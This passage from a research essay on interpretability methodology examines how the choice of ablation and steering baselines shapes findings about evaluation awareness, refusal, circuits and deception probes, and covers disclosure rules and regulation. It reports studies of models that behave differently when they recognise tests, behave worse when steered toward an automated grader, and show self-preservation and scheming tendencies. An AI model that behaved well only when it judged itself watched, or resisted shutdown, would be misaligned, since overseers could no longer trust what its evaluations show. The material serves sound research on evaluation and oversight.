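The overlap with refusal in the two-coordinate example also occurs in a real model. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons (single coordinates inside the multilayer perceptrons) whose activity differed most between sentences in QwQ-32B's reasoning that mentioned a test and sentences that did not. They then fixed these neurons at their average values from the sentences that did not mention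 a test, a form of mean ablation.

Across QwQ-32B and three versions of another model, fixing 5,000 target neurons cut the rate at which the models mentioned tests from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. As a control, fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had little effect.

Fixing 30,000 target neurons lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4% on questions where QwQ-32B never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. The control lowered refusals to 54.5%, so about 8 points of the 10.1-point drop were specific to the target neurons. But those 8 points were not necessarily due to awareness, because the same neurons also write to a direction that promotes refusal.

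Feng and colleagues measured that direct effect by repeating the intervention while preserving what the model's neurons contributed to the refusal direction. On 440 questions with three runs each, this restored 48% to 57% of the lost refusals, depending on how many neurons they fixed. Removing statements about tests from the reasoning explained at most 4% to 10%. The remaining 39% to 47% is an upper limit on the effect of unexpressed awareness, since other internal changes could also have contributed. A comparison with random neurons could not have shown this division, because those neurons lacked the target neurons' connection to refusal.

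The control also matters for measuring awareness itself. Before QwQ-32B began to reason, the intervention lowered a probe's score for evaluation awareness by 1.98. The control, which fixed random neurons, lowered it by 1.07, more than half of the apparent loss of awareness.

#### Who is judging, and what they want

Some researchers contrast "You are talking to a real user" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". These sentences differ both in whether the conversation is a test and in whether the other party is human.

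*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* suggests that the second difference can matter. It describes a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair mentioning an automated grader and the other a human evaluator. Both prompts describe an evaluation, so they don't differ in whether there is a test. In scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, steering towards the automated grader still made the model behave worse, and steering towards the human made it behave better. In the blackmail scenario, the only effect was that steering towards the automated grader made the model behave slightly better.

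A commenter on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* reproduced the results, then tried to isolate the effects of the evaluator and the criterion. The commenter took a direction for each, removed what the two had in common, and steered with them separately. Another commenter suggested that the model, a version of Qwen, had learned to associate the word "human" with honesty and cooperation. If so, a vector intended to suppress evaluation awareness could change behaviour by activating the concept of a person.

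Sycophancy may also be part of the mixture. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy-related features raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features related to *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals a model's developers did not intend. A researcher who tested only the scheming features might have taken the rise as evidence that scheming models look out for tests.

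#### Exams and safety tests

Models can also recognise different kinds of test. In analysing models' reasoning, Donnelly and colleagues distinguished recognising a test question from recognising an intention to evaluate the model. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Qwen3.5-27B recognised a test question in 34.5% of responses and an intention to evaluate it in none. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the figures were 0.5% and 14.0%.

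A vector built from exam questions might suppress the model's recognition of exams but not of safety tests. A researcher might then see fewer mentions of testing overall, but the safety results would still come from a model that recognised the safety test.

#### Format, and context without behaviour

A small independent study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tried to separate evaluation awareness from the format of a question. It presented each question both as a test and as ordinary use, and in each case used both a benchmark format and a natural one. The difference-of-means direction distinguished test from ordinary use with an AUC of about 0.99 on new questions with familiar wording. On new wording with matched formats, the AUC fell to about 0.81.

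The drop varied greatly by layer. Layer 24 fell from 0.99 on the original prompts to 0.635 on the new ones, about the same as random directions and simple features such as prompt length. Layers 8 to 14 scored between 0.865 and 0.910 on the new prompts. The best score on the original prompts therefore came from a layer that mostly tracked their wording.

The study also tested whether the direction controlled deliberate underperformance. At layer 12, steering from one extreme to the other changed accuracy on 300 questions by less than 2 points, not clearly more than 24 random directions did. At layer 24, it changed accuracy by 11.3 points, but the wrong way, and random vectors had effects at least as large. Without that control, the size of the change might have seemed impressive.

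The direction appears to represent the context, not the behaviour that the context is supposed to trigger. However, the steering was weak, and stronger steering might affect behaviour. The model was also underperforming because a prompt told it to, and a model that learned to underperform in training might respond differently.

### Checking steering against a known answer

Nobody knows how an ordinary model would behave if it truly believed it was deployed. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steered several models towards and away from test awareness and found that the effects on safety differed in both size and direction. Test awareness might affect these models differently, or the differences might come from whatever else the vectors contained.

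*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B left its rate of self-preservation nearly unchanged, while steering towards awareness cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. The paper treats the first result as evidence that awareness had not been distorting its measurements. But only 0.8% of unsteered responses contained keywords for awareness, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. Steering towards awareness raised that share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered self-preservation by 16.8, so many of the responses that changed must have lacked the keywords. A control vector would help to show whether awareness contributed to those changes.

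Researchers can get round this by training a model whose behaviour in deployment they already know. Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. They built their steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not simply have captured the new behaviour. Steering made the trained model write code as if deployed, even when the prompt still contained a sign of evaluation. This is good evidence that steering can work, although a model that has learned one clear rule may be easier to steer than one with many reasons for behaving well.

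Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to remove the sign by steering with the most effective vector they had found and, separately, by stating in the prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation.

| Test | Sign appears, no steering | With the vector | With the statement |
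|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| EvalAwareBench (evaluation awareness) | 11.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The vector almost eliminated the sign on the last two tests but left it in most answers to exam questions. If the sign tracks recognition, a model steered with this vector would still recognise most of its exams. The statement worked on all four tests, though it may have changed the model's use of the sign without changing what the model recognised.

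The same vector was poor at detecting awareness. Donnelly and colleagues used it and three other contrast directions, one of them from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, to predict when the sign would appear. Just before the model started reasoning, the directions had median AUCs of 0.45 to 0.56, close to guessing. The sign mostly tracked the recognition of test questions, so these directions may represent some other part of evaluation awareness. Either way, a vector that could change the behaviour did not reliably predict when it would occur.

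Researchers can vary evaluation awareness without a steering vector by changing the test itself. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task affected awareness more than the realism of the scenario, and that removing instructions to reflect on the situation eliminated awareness even in capable models. A researcher could run a safety test with and without such instructions, and then with the target vector and several controls. If misconduct rises both when the instructions are removed and when the target vector suppresses awareness, but not under the controls, the rise is much less likely to be due to an accidental property of the vector.

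## Measuring how far a finding depends on its baseline

Running a steering test with several controls gives some idea of how much the result depends on the comparison. Researchers can do the same for any interpretability finding by repeating the analysis with different baselines and changing nothing else. The amount by which the conclusion changes is the finding's *baseline sensitivity*.

In a related practice called *multiverse analysis*, social scientists repeat a study's analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices, such as which outliers to drop. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) sets out steps for doing this, most of which also apply when the choice is a baseline.

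### A procedure

Suppose a researcher believes that one attention head makes a chat model refuse harmful biology requests. She plans to ablate the head and measure how far the refusal rate falls.

1. Write the claim as a contrast. "This head drives refusal" does not give an alternative. "This head makes the model refuse harmful biology requests when it would answer harmless ones" does.
2. List the baselines that would answer that question. Here they include the head's average output on harmless biology requests and its output on one closely matched harmless request.
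3. Fix the list before looking at any results, and record why other baselines are not on it.
4. Rerun the analysis with all else unchanged, including the prompts, the outcome measure and any limit on circuit size.
5. Summarise the change with a measure that suits the claim.
6. Decide what survives. If the claim holds under every baseline on the list, it can stand as written. If it holds under only some of them, the researcher should name those baselines in the claim.

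Drawing up the list takes the most judgement. Short and colleagues call a choice *defensible* if it could pass peer review as the only one a study used. Two choices are *equivalent* if researchers can expect them to give practically the same answer to the same question. Zero ablation and mean ablation are both defensible, but they often remove different information, so researchers cannot assume they are equivalent.

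Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, recommend combining only the alternatives that there is theoretical reason to treat as equivalent, and exploring uncertain ones separately. In the example, using the head's average output on other harmful requests as the baseline would test a different question, whether the head distinguishes one kind of harm from another. A baseline of zeros is an uncertain case, because the researcher does not know how later layers respond to a head that outputs nothing.

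### Choosing a measure

| Result | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A set of components, such as a circuit | Jaccard index | Different sets may do the same job |
| A ranking of tokens or components | Rank correlation | A change at the top of a long list |
| Whether each feature raises or lowers the output | Share of signs that change | How large the effects are |
| The size of one effect | Smallest and largest values | Which baselines produced them |
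| Results from many combinations of choices | Share of variance due to the baseline | The effect of one particular change |

The *Jaccard index* is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items across both. If two circuits of 20 connections share 10, they contain 30 distinct connections, so the index is 10/30, or 0.33, even though each circuit shares half its connections with the other. The index also falls when the circuits differ in size. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside a circuit of 40 scores only 0.25.

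When comparing attributions, agreement on the most important features usually matters more than agreement on the rest. If changing the baseline swaps the top two of 100 tokens and leaves the others in order, the rank correlation stays above 0.999, but a researcher who reports only the top token will name a different one. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) therefore includes measures restricted to the top few features, such as the share of them that two explanations have in common and the share that also have the same sign or rank.

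*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices in searches for the "John and Mary" circuit in GPT-2 small, including the kind of ablation and the counterfactual prompts. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about which layers it mainly used and how large it was. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common in late layers.

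The interaction between the kind of ablation and the counterfactual prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variance in circuit size. Using the same ablation throughout lowered the disagreement between statements only to 70.1%, while using the same outcome measure lowered it to 59.4%. The baseline therefore seems very important for circuit size and much less important for the disagreement between statements. Neither result gives the effect of changing the baseline alone, because the other choices also varied. Shares of variance also depend on how widely researchers vary each choice, as in the study of instruction pairs for deception probes.

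Comparing only circuits of the same size reduced the disagreement to 27.5%, which is a good reason to hold size fixed in the rerun. Mahale studied only one model and one task, so these percentages may not apply to other models or tasks.

### How much circuits change

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured the stability of circuits on three tasks: the "John and Mary" task, making a verb agree with its noun, and completing a span of years. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and an instruction-tuned version of the latter.

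The exact effect of patching a connection in GPT-2 small varied across prompts, with a standard deviation that was often about half the mean. For larger models, researchers usually rely on faster estimates based on gradients. The standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded the mean.

The average can be reliable despite this variation. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of 2 gives the average a standard error of only 0.2. But a circuit search keeps some connections and drops others, so a small change in the averages can change which borderline connections it keeps.

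To test how much a circuit depends on the prompts sampled, Méloux and colleagues made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original data, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. Pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. The average was 0.33 for the instruction-tuned Llama on the span-of-years task and 1.00 for GPT-2 small on verb agreement, where the circuit had only one connection.

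They also ran the search in seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama and compared each circuit with the median circuit. Three of the comparisons scored below 0.1:

- 0.071 on the "John and Mary" task, after a change in how the search estimated effects
- 0.098 on the span of years, after changes in the estimation method and the baseline
- 0.086 on the span of years, after changes in how the search combined effects across prompts and in the baseline

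None of these results isolates the baseline. Three of the seven configurations do, because they differ only in what replaces an activation.

| Comparison | Span of years | "John and Mary" | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.960 |
| Mean at each token position | 0.298 | 1.000 | 0.808 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 0.571 | 0.182 | 1.000 |
| Average between resampled datasets | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

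In each column, one baseline reproduces the median circuit exactly, so the other two scores compare baselines directly. The 0.571 is less worrying than it looks because all 16 connections in the circuit found with counterfactual prompts are among the 28 in the circuit found with means. The 0.182 on the "John and Mary" task comes from circuits of six and seven connections that have two in common. Those circuits disagreed with the full model on about 70% to 80% of prompts, so they did not explain its behaviour well.

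The last row shows that resampling the prompts changed the circuits about as much as changing the baseline did, so the table does not show that these circuits depend on the baseline beyond sampling error. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the baseline comparison on each resampled dataset.

Méloux and colleagues also tested nine noise amplitudes, from 0.01 to 5, in GPT-2 small. The circuits changed as the noise grew, and their overlap varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. They point out that changing the amplitude changes what is being tested, because the components that respond to a small disturbance may differ from those that respond to a large one.

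Under one tentative proposal, a circuit counts as stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. In the accompanying tests, only the circuit with one connection met this standard. The threshold applies to resampling, so a circuit could pass it and still change completely under another baseline. The index also gives every connection equal weight, which can hide a few stable connections within an unstable circuit. Across 330 circuits found under varied settings for the year-span task in GPT-2 small, seven connections appeared more than 80% of the time. A researcher could reasonably make a claim about those seven even if the complete circuit failed the test.

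### Sampling error and baseline sensitivity

Sampling error arises because researchers test a limited number of prompts. Using four times as many independent prompts roughly halves the standard error. More prompts also give a better estimate of the difference between two baselines, but they won't remove a real difference.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) includes both kinds of variation. It builds steering vectors from connections between features in different layers of a model. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers kept the positive prompts fixed and changed the negative ones. They also redrew both sets at random.

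| Change to the prompts | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: effect | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| Both sets redrawn | 0.43 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.073 |
| New negatives of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Unrelated web text as negatives | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

Overlap is the Jaccard index with the original connections, and effect is how much steering reduced the behaviour. With unrelated web text as the baseline, few of the original toxicity connections remained, but steering kept about 70% of its effect. The claim that this contrast yields a vector that reduces toxicity therefore holds under both baselines, but a claim about which connections matter depends on the baseline.

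For sycophancy, using web text as the negatives eliminated the effect. The researchers explain that web text lacked the multiple-choice format of the positive prompts, so the method could not isolate sycophancy. However, new negatives of the same kind as the originals also reduced the effect, from 0.070 to 0.014. With only one new set of negatives, a researcher cannot tell how much of the change comes from the kind of text and how much from the particular examples. She needs several draws for each baseline to compare the variation within baselines with the difference between them.

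Better estimation can also reduce sampling error. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed a method whose circuits varied no more across samples than those from a standard method, and often less. But different wordings of the same task still produced different circuits. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups with almost no overlap. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different components for different wordings. If so, more data would not make the circuits converge.

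### Two questions or an artefact

When results from two baselines differ by more than sampling error can explain, the two comparisons may be measuring different things, as they were with the bread recipe and the history remarks for the toy monitor. Or one result may be an artefact of how the researcher ran or scored the comparison.

When two baselines give different results, the researcher can start by writing out the contrast each one makes. If both contrasts describe situations the model could encounter, the disagreement may be informative. If one baseline is a row of zeros that the model never produces, the researcher should check whether a natural replacement gives the same result.

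A researcher can then test each circuit on the other baseline's contrast. If the two circuits perform different jobs, each should do better on its own contrast. If they work equally well on both, the difference in their connections probably comes from the search that found them. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used this test on a protein model that detects repeated sequences. Circuits found with different counterfactuals shared a core, and the choice of counterfactual affected their size more than it affected the underlying mechanism.

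A test like this is convincing only if it can detect real differences. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found different-looking circuits when models copied rare and common words, but the circuits worked on both kinds. They then trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected the difference.

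Other circuits are not interchangeable. After adjusting for overall accuracy, Mahale's circuits agreed on which prompts they got right barely more often than expected by chance. But a third of them had only ten connections, and circuits that small got about half the prompts right. Many of the disagreements may therefore be between poor explanations rather than accurate accounts of different mechanisms.

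The scoring can also create a disagreement. Wu and colleagues describe one prompt on which a circuit's error score was 0.267 with 31 connections but rose to around 80 when they added more. Scores this extreme usually came from prompts whose clean and counterfactual versions produced almost the same output. Dividing by the small difference between the two outputs inflates the score, just as weak corruption can inflate recovery.

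### Four baselines for one refusal result

Suppose the researcher studying refusal gets the following results. A positive number means the refusal rate on harmful biology requests fell, and a negative number means it rose.

| Replacement for the head's output | Effect on refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average over harmless biology requests | +12 |
| Output on a matched harmless biology request | +9 |
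| Average over other harmful requests | +1 |
| Zeros | −3 |

The average effect is +4.75 points, but none of the four baselines gave a result close to that. The average also depends on how many baselines of each kind she tried, even though the head stays the same. Without the zeros baseline it would be about +7.3, and with two more baselines that gave −3 it would be about +2.2.

Counting results is no better. Three of the four effects are positive, but this does not mean the head has a 75% chance of supporting refusal, because the baselines are not random draws from a population and some may be near-duplicates. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) discusses this mistake as an "illusion of probability".

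Suppose each effect was measured on a separate set of prompts and has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between +12 and +9 then has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the true effect may be the same under both harmless baselines. The other two results are within two standard errors of zero, so −3 is not good evidence that removing the head makes the model refuse more often.

The +1 does not contradict the claim either, because an average over other harmful requests can still carry the signal that a request is harmful. The result with zeros is harder to interpret. The researcher could check how close the head's output normally comes to zero and try intermediate values before drawing a conclusion from it.

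Replacing this head's output with its output on harmless biology requests lowered refusals of harmful ones by 9 to 12 percentage points. Using the head's average output on other harmful requests, or zeros, had no clear effect. These results do not support the claim that the head causes refusal or the claim that it has no reliable effect.

### Can odd baselines discredit any finding?

A critic who tries enough baselines will probably find one that makes an effect disappear. If every such baseline counted against a finding, few findings would survive. Del Giudice and Gangestad raise the same concern about multiverse analysis. Suppose an analysis has five choices with two options each, and only one option in each pair is justified. Then only one of the 32 combinations is fully justified, and a summary of all 32 mostly reflects unjustified ones.

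Rohrer and colleagues describe a case in which this seems to have happened. A set of multiverse analyses had reported widely varying results. A later reanalysis, focused on one clear question, found that many of the statistical models were not justified for answering it and that much of the variation came from those models.

A baseline should count against a claim only if it addresses the same question as the claim. Replacing an attention head's output with random numbers a hundred times larger than normal might stop the model from writing coherent text, but it wouldn't show how the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

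Researchers could use this rule as an excuse to discard inconvenient results. Rohrer and colleagues warn that researchers may decide which analyses are equivalent based on whether they support the conclusion they want. The researcher should therefore fix the list of baselines in advance and explain why she left out any others. Critics can then challenge those reasons or propose another baseline that fits the same contrast.

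Narrowing the list does not always rescue a finding. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examined three well-known multiverse analyses, keeping only models that fitted stated assumptions about cause and effect. One finding still looked fragile, another's instability came from models that the assumptions ruled out, and the third was no longer judged fragile. Similarly, if a matched harmless request had given −3 points with a small standard error, the refusal claim would be doubtful, no matter how many other baselines supported it.

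## Reporting the baseline and enforcing disclosure

In the last example, ablating one attention head lowered refusals by 12 percentage points or raised them by 3, depending on what replaced the head's output. Whichever number the researcher publishes, she needs to report the baseline too, so that readers can tell what she found. If a company or regulator will rely on the result, somebody else may need to check that she reported the baseline fully.

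### What to disclose

A full disclosure has seven parts. The right-hand column shows what she might write, with some invented details added to the example.

| Item | Entry for the refusal head |
|---|---|
| Contrast, in words | Why the model refuses harmful biology requests but answers harmless ones |
| Baseline data | The head's average output at the last token of 500 harmless biology requests, published with the code |
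| Reason for the choice | These requests share the topic of the harmful ones, but the model answers them |
| Alternatives tried | A matched harmless request, an average over other harmful requests, and zeros |
| Result for each | Refusals fell by 12 points with the chosen baseline; with the alternatives they fell by 9, fell by 1 and rose by 3 (standard error 2 points each) |
| Controls | The same replacement in ten other heads of that layer changed refusals by at most 2 points |
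| Claim | Giving the head its average output for harmless biology requests lowers refusals of harmful ones by about 12 points |

The baseline data needs the most detail. Méloux and colleagues point out that a component's importance score depends on both the component and how the researcher generated the counterfactuals. The phrase "mean ablation" doesn't specify which prompts the average covers, or whether the researcher averaged over all token positions together or each one separately. Their tests showed that the second choice alone can greatly change a circuit. If a language model wrote the counterfactual prompts, other researchers will need its name, its instructions and any filtering rules, or the prompts themselves.

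The alternatives should include baselines that the researcher tried and abandoned. Readers will judge a clear result differently if they know it came after five unclear ones.

Published work sometimes omits the baseline altogether, as Yuan, Nie and colleagues did in their SHAP analysis of refusals.

### Wording the claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the evidence they need, using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Claims of association are at the bottom and need only observations, such as a probe that predicts refusal from activations. Claims about interventions need an experiment that changes the activations. Counterfactual claims are at the top and concern a particular occasion, such as whether the model would have refused a specific jailbreak if one activation had been different. Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher level.

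One study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. Typically, a paper presented a probe result as showing that "the model encodes" a concept, or a patching result as "the circuit" for a task. The share of such claims averaged 64% in papers about finding circuits and 35% in applied papers.

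These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main labelling under human oversight. When seven language models labelled the same claims from a fixed prompt, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues also stress that they measured wording, and that a high rate is not evidence against the findings.

Choosing a more modest verb may not solve the problem, because researchers disagree about what the verbs mean. The guide for labelling claims ranks "encodes" highest, yet the checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association claim. Stating the comparison itself in the sentence is safer.

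The ladder also does not specify a baseline. All four ablations of the refusal head are interventions, so they are on the same level even though their results differ. Joshi and colleagues' formula for whether a component is necessary sets its activations to zero. By that test alone, the refusal head would probably look unnecessary.

Suppose a developer described the default deception probe from Natarajan and colleagues' study as follows:

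> The model encodes deception, and our probe detects it with an AUC of 0.98.

The published results support this instead:

> We trained a probe to distinguish factual statements that followed an instruction to deceive from those that followed an instruction to be honest. Its AUC was 0.984 on a dataset of straightforward lies and 0.374 on one where models had an incentive to lie.

The new version is longer and less impressive, but it shows readers that this probe may be the wrong tool to monitor a model for lies it wasn't asked to tell.

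### How strict a control should be

A well-worded claim can still rest on a weak control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes pairing every favourable result with a control that resembles it as closely as possible but carries no information about the variable in question, and counting only the excess over that control as evidence.

As a test case, Eftekharizadeh examined whether a model's explanation of its own answer draws on what caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often than on the same questions without the sentence. Their explanations rarely mentioned the expert, but the models might still have used the expert's opinion internally when writing them, so Eftekharizadeh looked for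 a direction in the activations that represented which option the expert had named.

In Llama-3.2-3B, such a direction was easy to find. Erasing it shifted the model's prediction at the start of its explanation by 0.28% of the shift caused by changing the expert's choice. This effect was tiny but clearly larger than that of erasing a random direction with a similar spread to real activations. From this comparison alone, a researcher could have reported that the explanation uses the expert's opinion.

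Eftekharizadeh then fitted a control direction by the same procedure, but with scrambled labels for which option the expert had named. Erasing the control direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. At 70%, the expert's opinion could explain only about 0.08 of the original 0.28 percentage points. The claim failed under the rule set beforehand, which required the control to reproduce less than half of the effect, with allowance for sampling error.

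The size of the change also matters. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, one test did meet the standard, but the real direction changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled one and about twelve times as much as the random one. Directions of equal length can change an activation by different amounts, because the activation may have a large component along one direction and hardly any along another. Researchers should therefore report how much each control direction changed the activations, not just its length.

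Results from the same model show why it helps to set the rules before looking at the test data. Erasing the direction had an effect of 0.18%, clearly above zero, on the data used to set up the experiment. On the test data, the estimated effect was −0.06%, and its margin of error included zero.

Under this standard, a failed control means only that the claim is "not established". If a developer's best candidate for a deception mechanism fails the control, that does not show that the model lacks one. The developer may have looked in the wrong layer or tested the wrong kind of direction.

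Even this control was imperfect, because scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared. Eftekharizadeh therefore calls it a stress test and does not claim that it isolates the expert's opinion. The "controls" entry of a disclosure should include limitations like this one.

### Who picks the baseline

Disclosure lets readers judge a baseline, but it leaves the choice with whoever runs the analysis. A developer that wants to release a model has reason to prefer baselines that make the model look safe, and can usually find a respectable justification for them. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) showed that an audited party can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature through its choice of background data. Honest researchers can also mislead readers if they try several baselines and publish the one with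 the clearest result.

Several levers could limit this freedom or make it easier to detect abuse.

| Lever | Who could require it | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering baselines in advance | Journals, funders, a developer's review board | Delay, and less room to follow up surprises | Researchers run the analysis first and register afterwards |
| Baselines held by the auditor | Regulators, or customers by contract | Model access and expert staff | The developer restricts access or picks a friendly auditor |
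| Released code and prompts | Conferences, journals, funders | Preparing the code and screening dangerous prompts | The release leaves out abandoned baselines |
| Shared benchmarks with fixed counterfactuals | Conferences, benchmark organisers | Building the data and renewing it | Researchers tune their methods to the benchmark |
| Conference checklists | Conference organisers | A little time per paper | Authors answer "yes" and nobody checks |
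| System-card templates | Developers, industry bodies, regulators | Drafting, and some loss of secrecy | Developers paste the same paragraph into every card |
| Third-party replication | Funders, regulators | Computing power, staff and model access | Replicators copy the original baseline |
| Regulation | Legislatures and agencies | Compliance work, and slow updates | Developers satisfy the wording with vague summaries |

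Registration works only if the entry is specific. A researcher who registers "mean ablation" can still choose among many averages after seeing the results. Registering twenty baselines leaves almost as much freedom, unless she also commits to reporting all twenty. Setting aside test data, as Eftekharizadeh did, gives some of the same protection, but unless somebody else holds the data, readers have to trust that the researcher looked at it only once.

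The UK AI Security Institute has tried something close to an auditor-held baseline. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell the institute's simulated coding sessions from real use. The real sessions came from the institute's own logs of its staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team summarised the tasks in those logs and ran the same tasks in the simulator, so the two sets involved the same work in different environments. The best model picked out the simulated session 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

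This test examined behaviour, not a model's internals, but the same arrangement could work for interpretability. Because the evaluator supplied the "real" sessions, a developer could not have chosen unusually artificial ones to make the simulator look good. But one organisation's coding sessions, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5, are a narrow sample of real use. Souly and colleagues also had the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, so an auditor with its own baseline may still depend on the developer for access.

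Releasing code is probably the easiest way to help critics, who can then swap in another baseline and rerun the analysis. This helps much less when the model is closed, since outsiders can't record or replace its activations. Some prompts in biology or cybersecurity studies are also too dangerous to publish. A developer could give those to an auditor and publish a description of how it wrote them.

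Fixed counterfactuals make results comparable, but they can favour methods that resemble the scoring, as in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Benchmark organisers could reduce this problem by keeping some counterfactuals private and replacing them from time to time.

Replication is most useful when the second team changes the comparison. The GLM-5 study, for example, was informative because it included control vectors from unrelated sentences. Rerunning the original code with the original prompts mostly shows whether the code works. Replicators also need some reward for their effort. The NeurIPS conference offers some academic credit through a 2026 reproducibility track for papers that the journal TMLR has accepted. For this track, NeurIPS strongly recommends sharing code but does not require it.

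### What conferences and laws require now

None of the main rules that now apply to authors and developers specifically requires them to disclose the baseline behind an interpretability result. The closest are the NeurIPS paper checklist, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (reproduced in part in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), and California's frontier AI law (available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

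| Rules | Describing methods | Reproducibility | Use of the word "baseline" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Authors state whether they gave the experimental details | Authors must offer some reasonable route, but need not release code | Rival methods only |
| EU Code, provisions on evaluation and reporting | Signatories describe how they ran and scored evaluations | Signatories must make evaluations reproducible | "Human baselines" only |
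| California law, reporting duties | Large developers summarise risk assessments and their results | No duty | None |

#### Conference checklists

The NeurIPS checklist mainly prompts disclosure. Organisers reject papers without review if the checklist is missing, but authors may answer "no" to a question and give a reason, which is typically not grounds for rejection according to the conference's reviewer guidance.

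Authors are already asked to state whether the whole project used more computing power than the experiments in the paper, for example because some experiments failed. This comes close to asking about abandoned baselines. It would be a small step to also ask interpretability researchers what replaced each ablated activation and which other replacements they tried.

Such a question might spread to other venues. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, based its 2024 guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist, and ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for language research, drew largely on the 2021 version for its own checklist.

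Software could do some of the checking. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model that checked 234 papers, volunteered by their authors, against the NeurIPS checklist. A similar assistant could flag a paper that reports an ablation without naming the replacement, but it could not detect from the paper alone whether the researchers had tried other replacements and not reported them.

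#### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Signing the Code is one voluntary way for them to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

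Signatories to the Code commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code defines reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same data, code, techniques and conditions. For an ablation or steering test, these would have to include the baseline. The Code's examples of how to show internal validity include controlling for confounding variables and rerunning evaluations while varying individual parts.

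A regulator could reasonably apply this to baselines. If a developer uses steering to argue that its model's good behaviour in tests is genuine, trying another control vector varies one part of the evaluation. The developer could reply that these are examples and not requirements, and that the Code's examples of evaluation methods do not include interpretability.

The Code's access rules may matter more than its wording on method. Evaluation teams, including independent ones, should get access to activations and gradients where appropriate, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. With that access, an outside team could try its own baselines. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed description of their evaluations if it asks for one, so the office could probably request baselines without any change to the Code. The public might not see them, because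 signatories publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce risk.

#### California's law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. When these large developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could meet these duties by writing that an "internal interpretability analysis" found no sign of deception.

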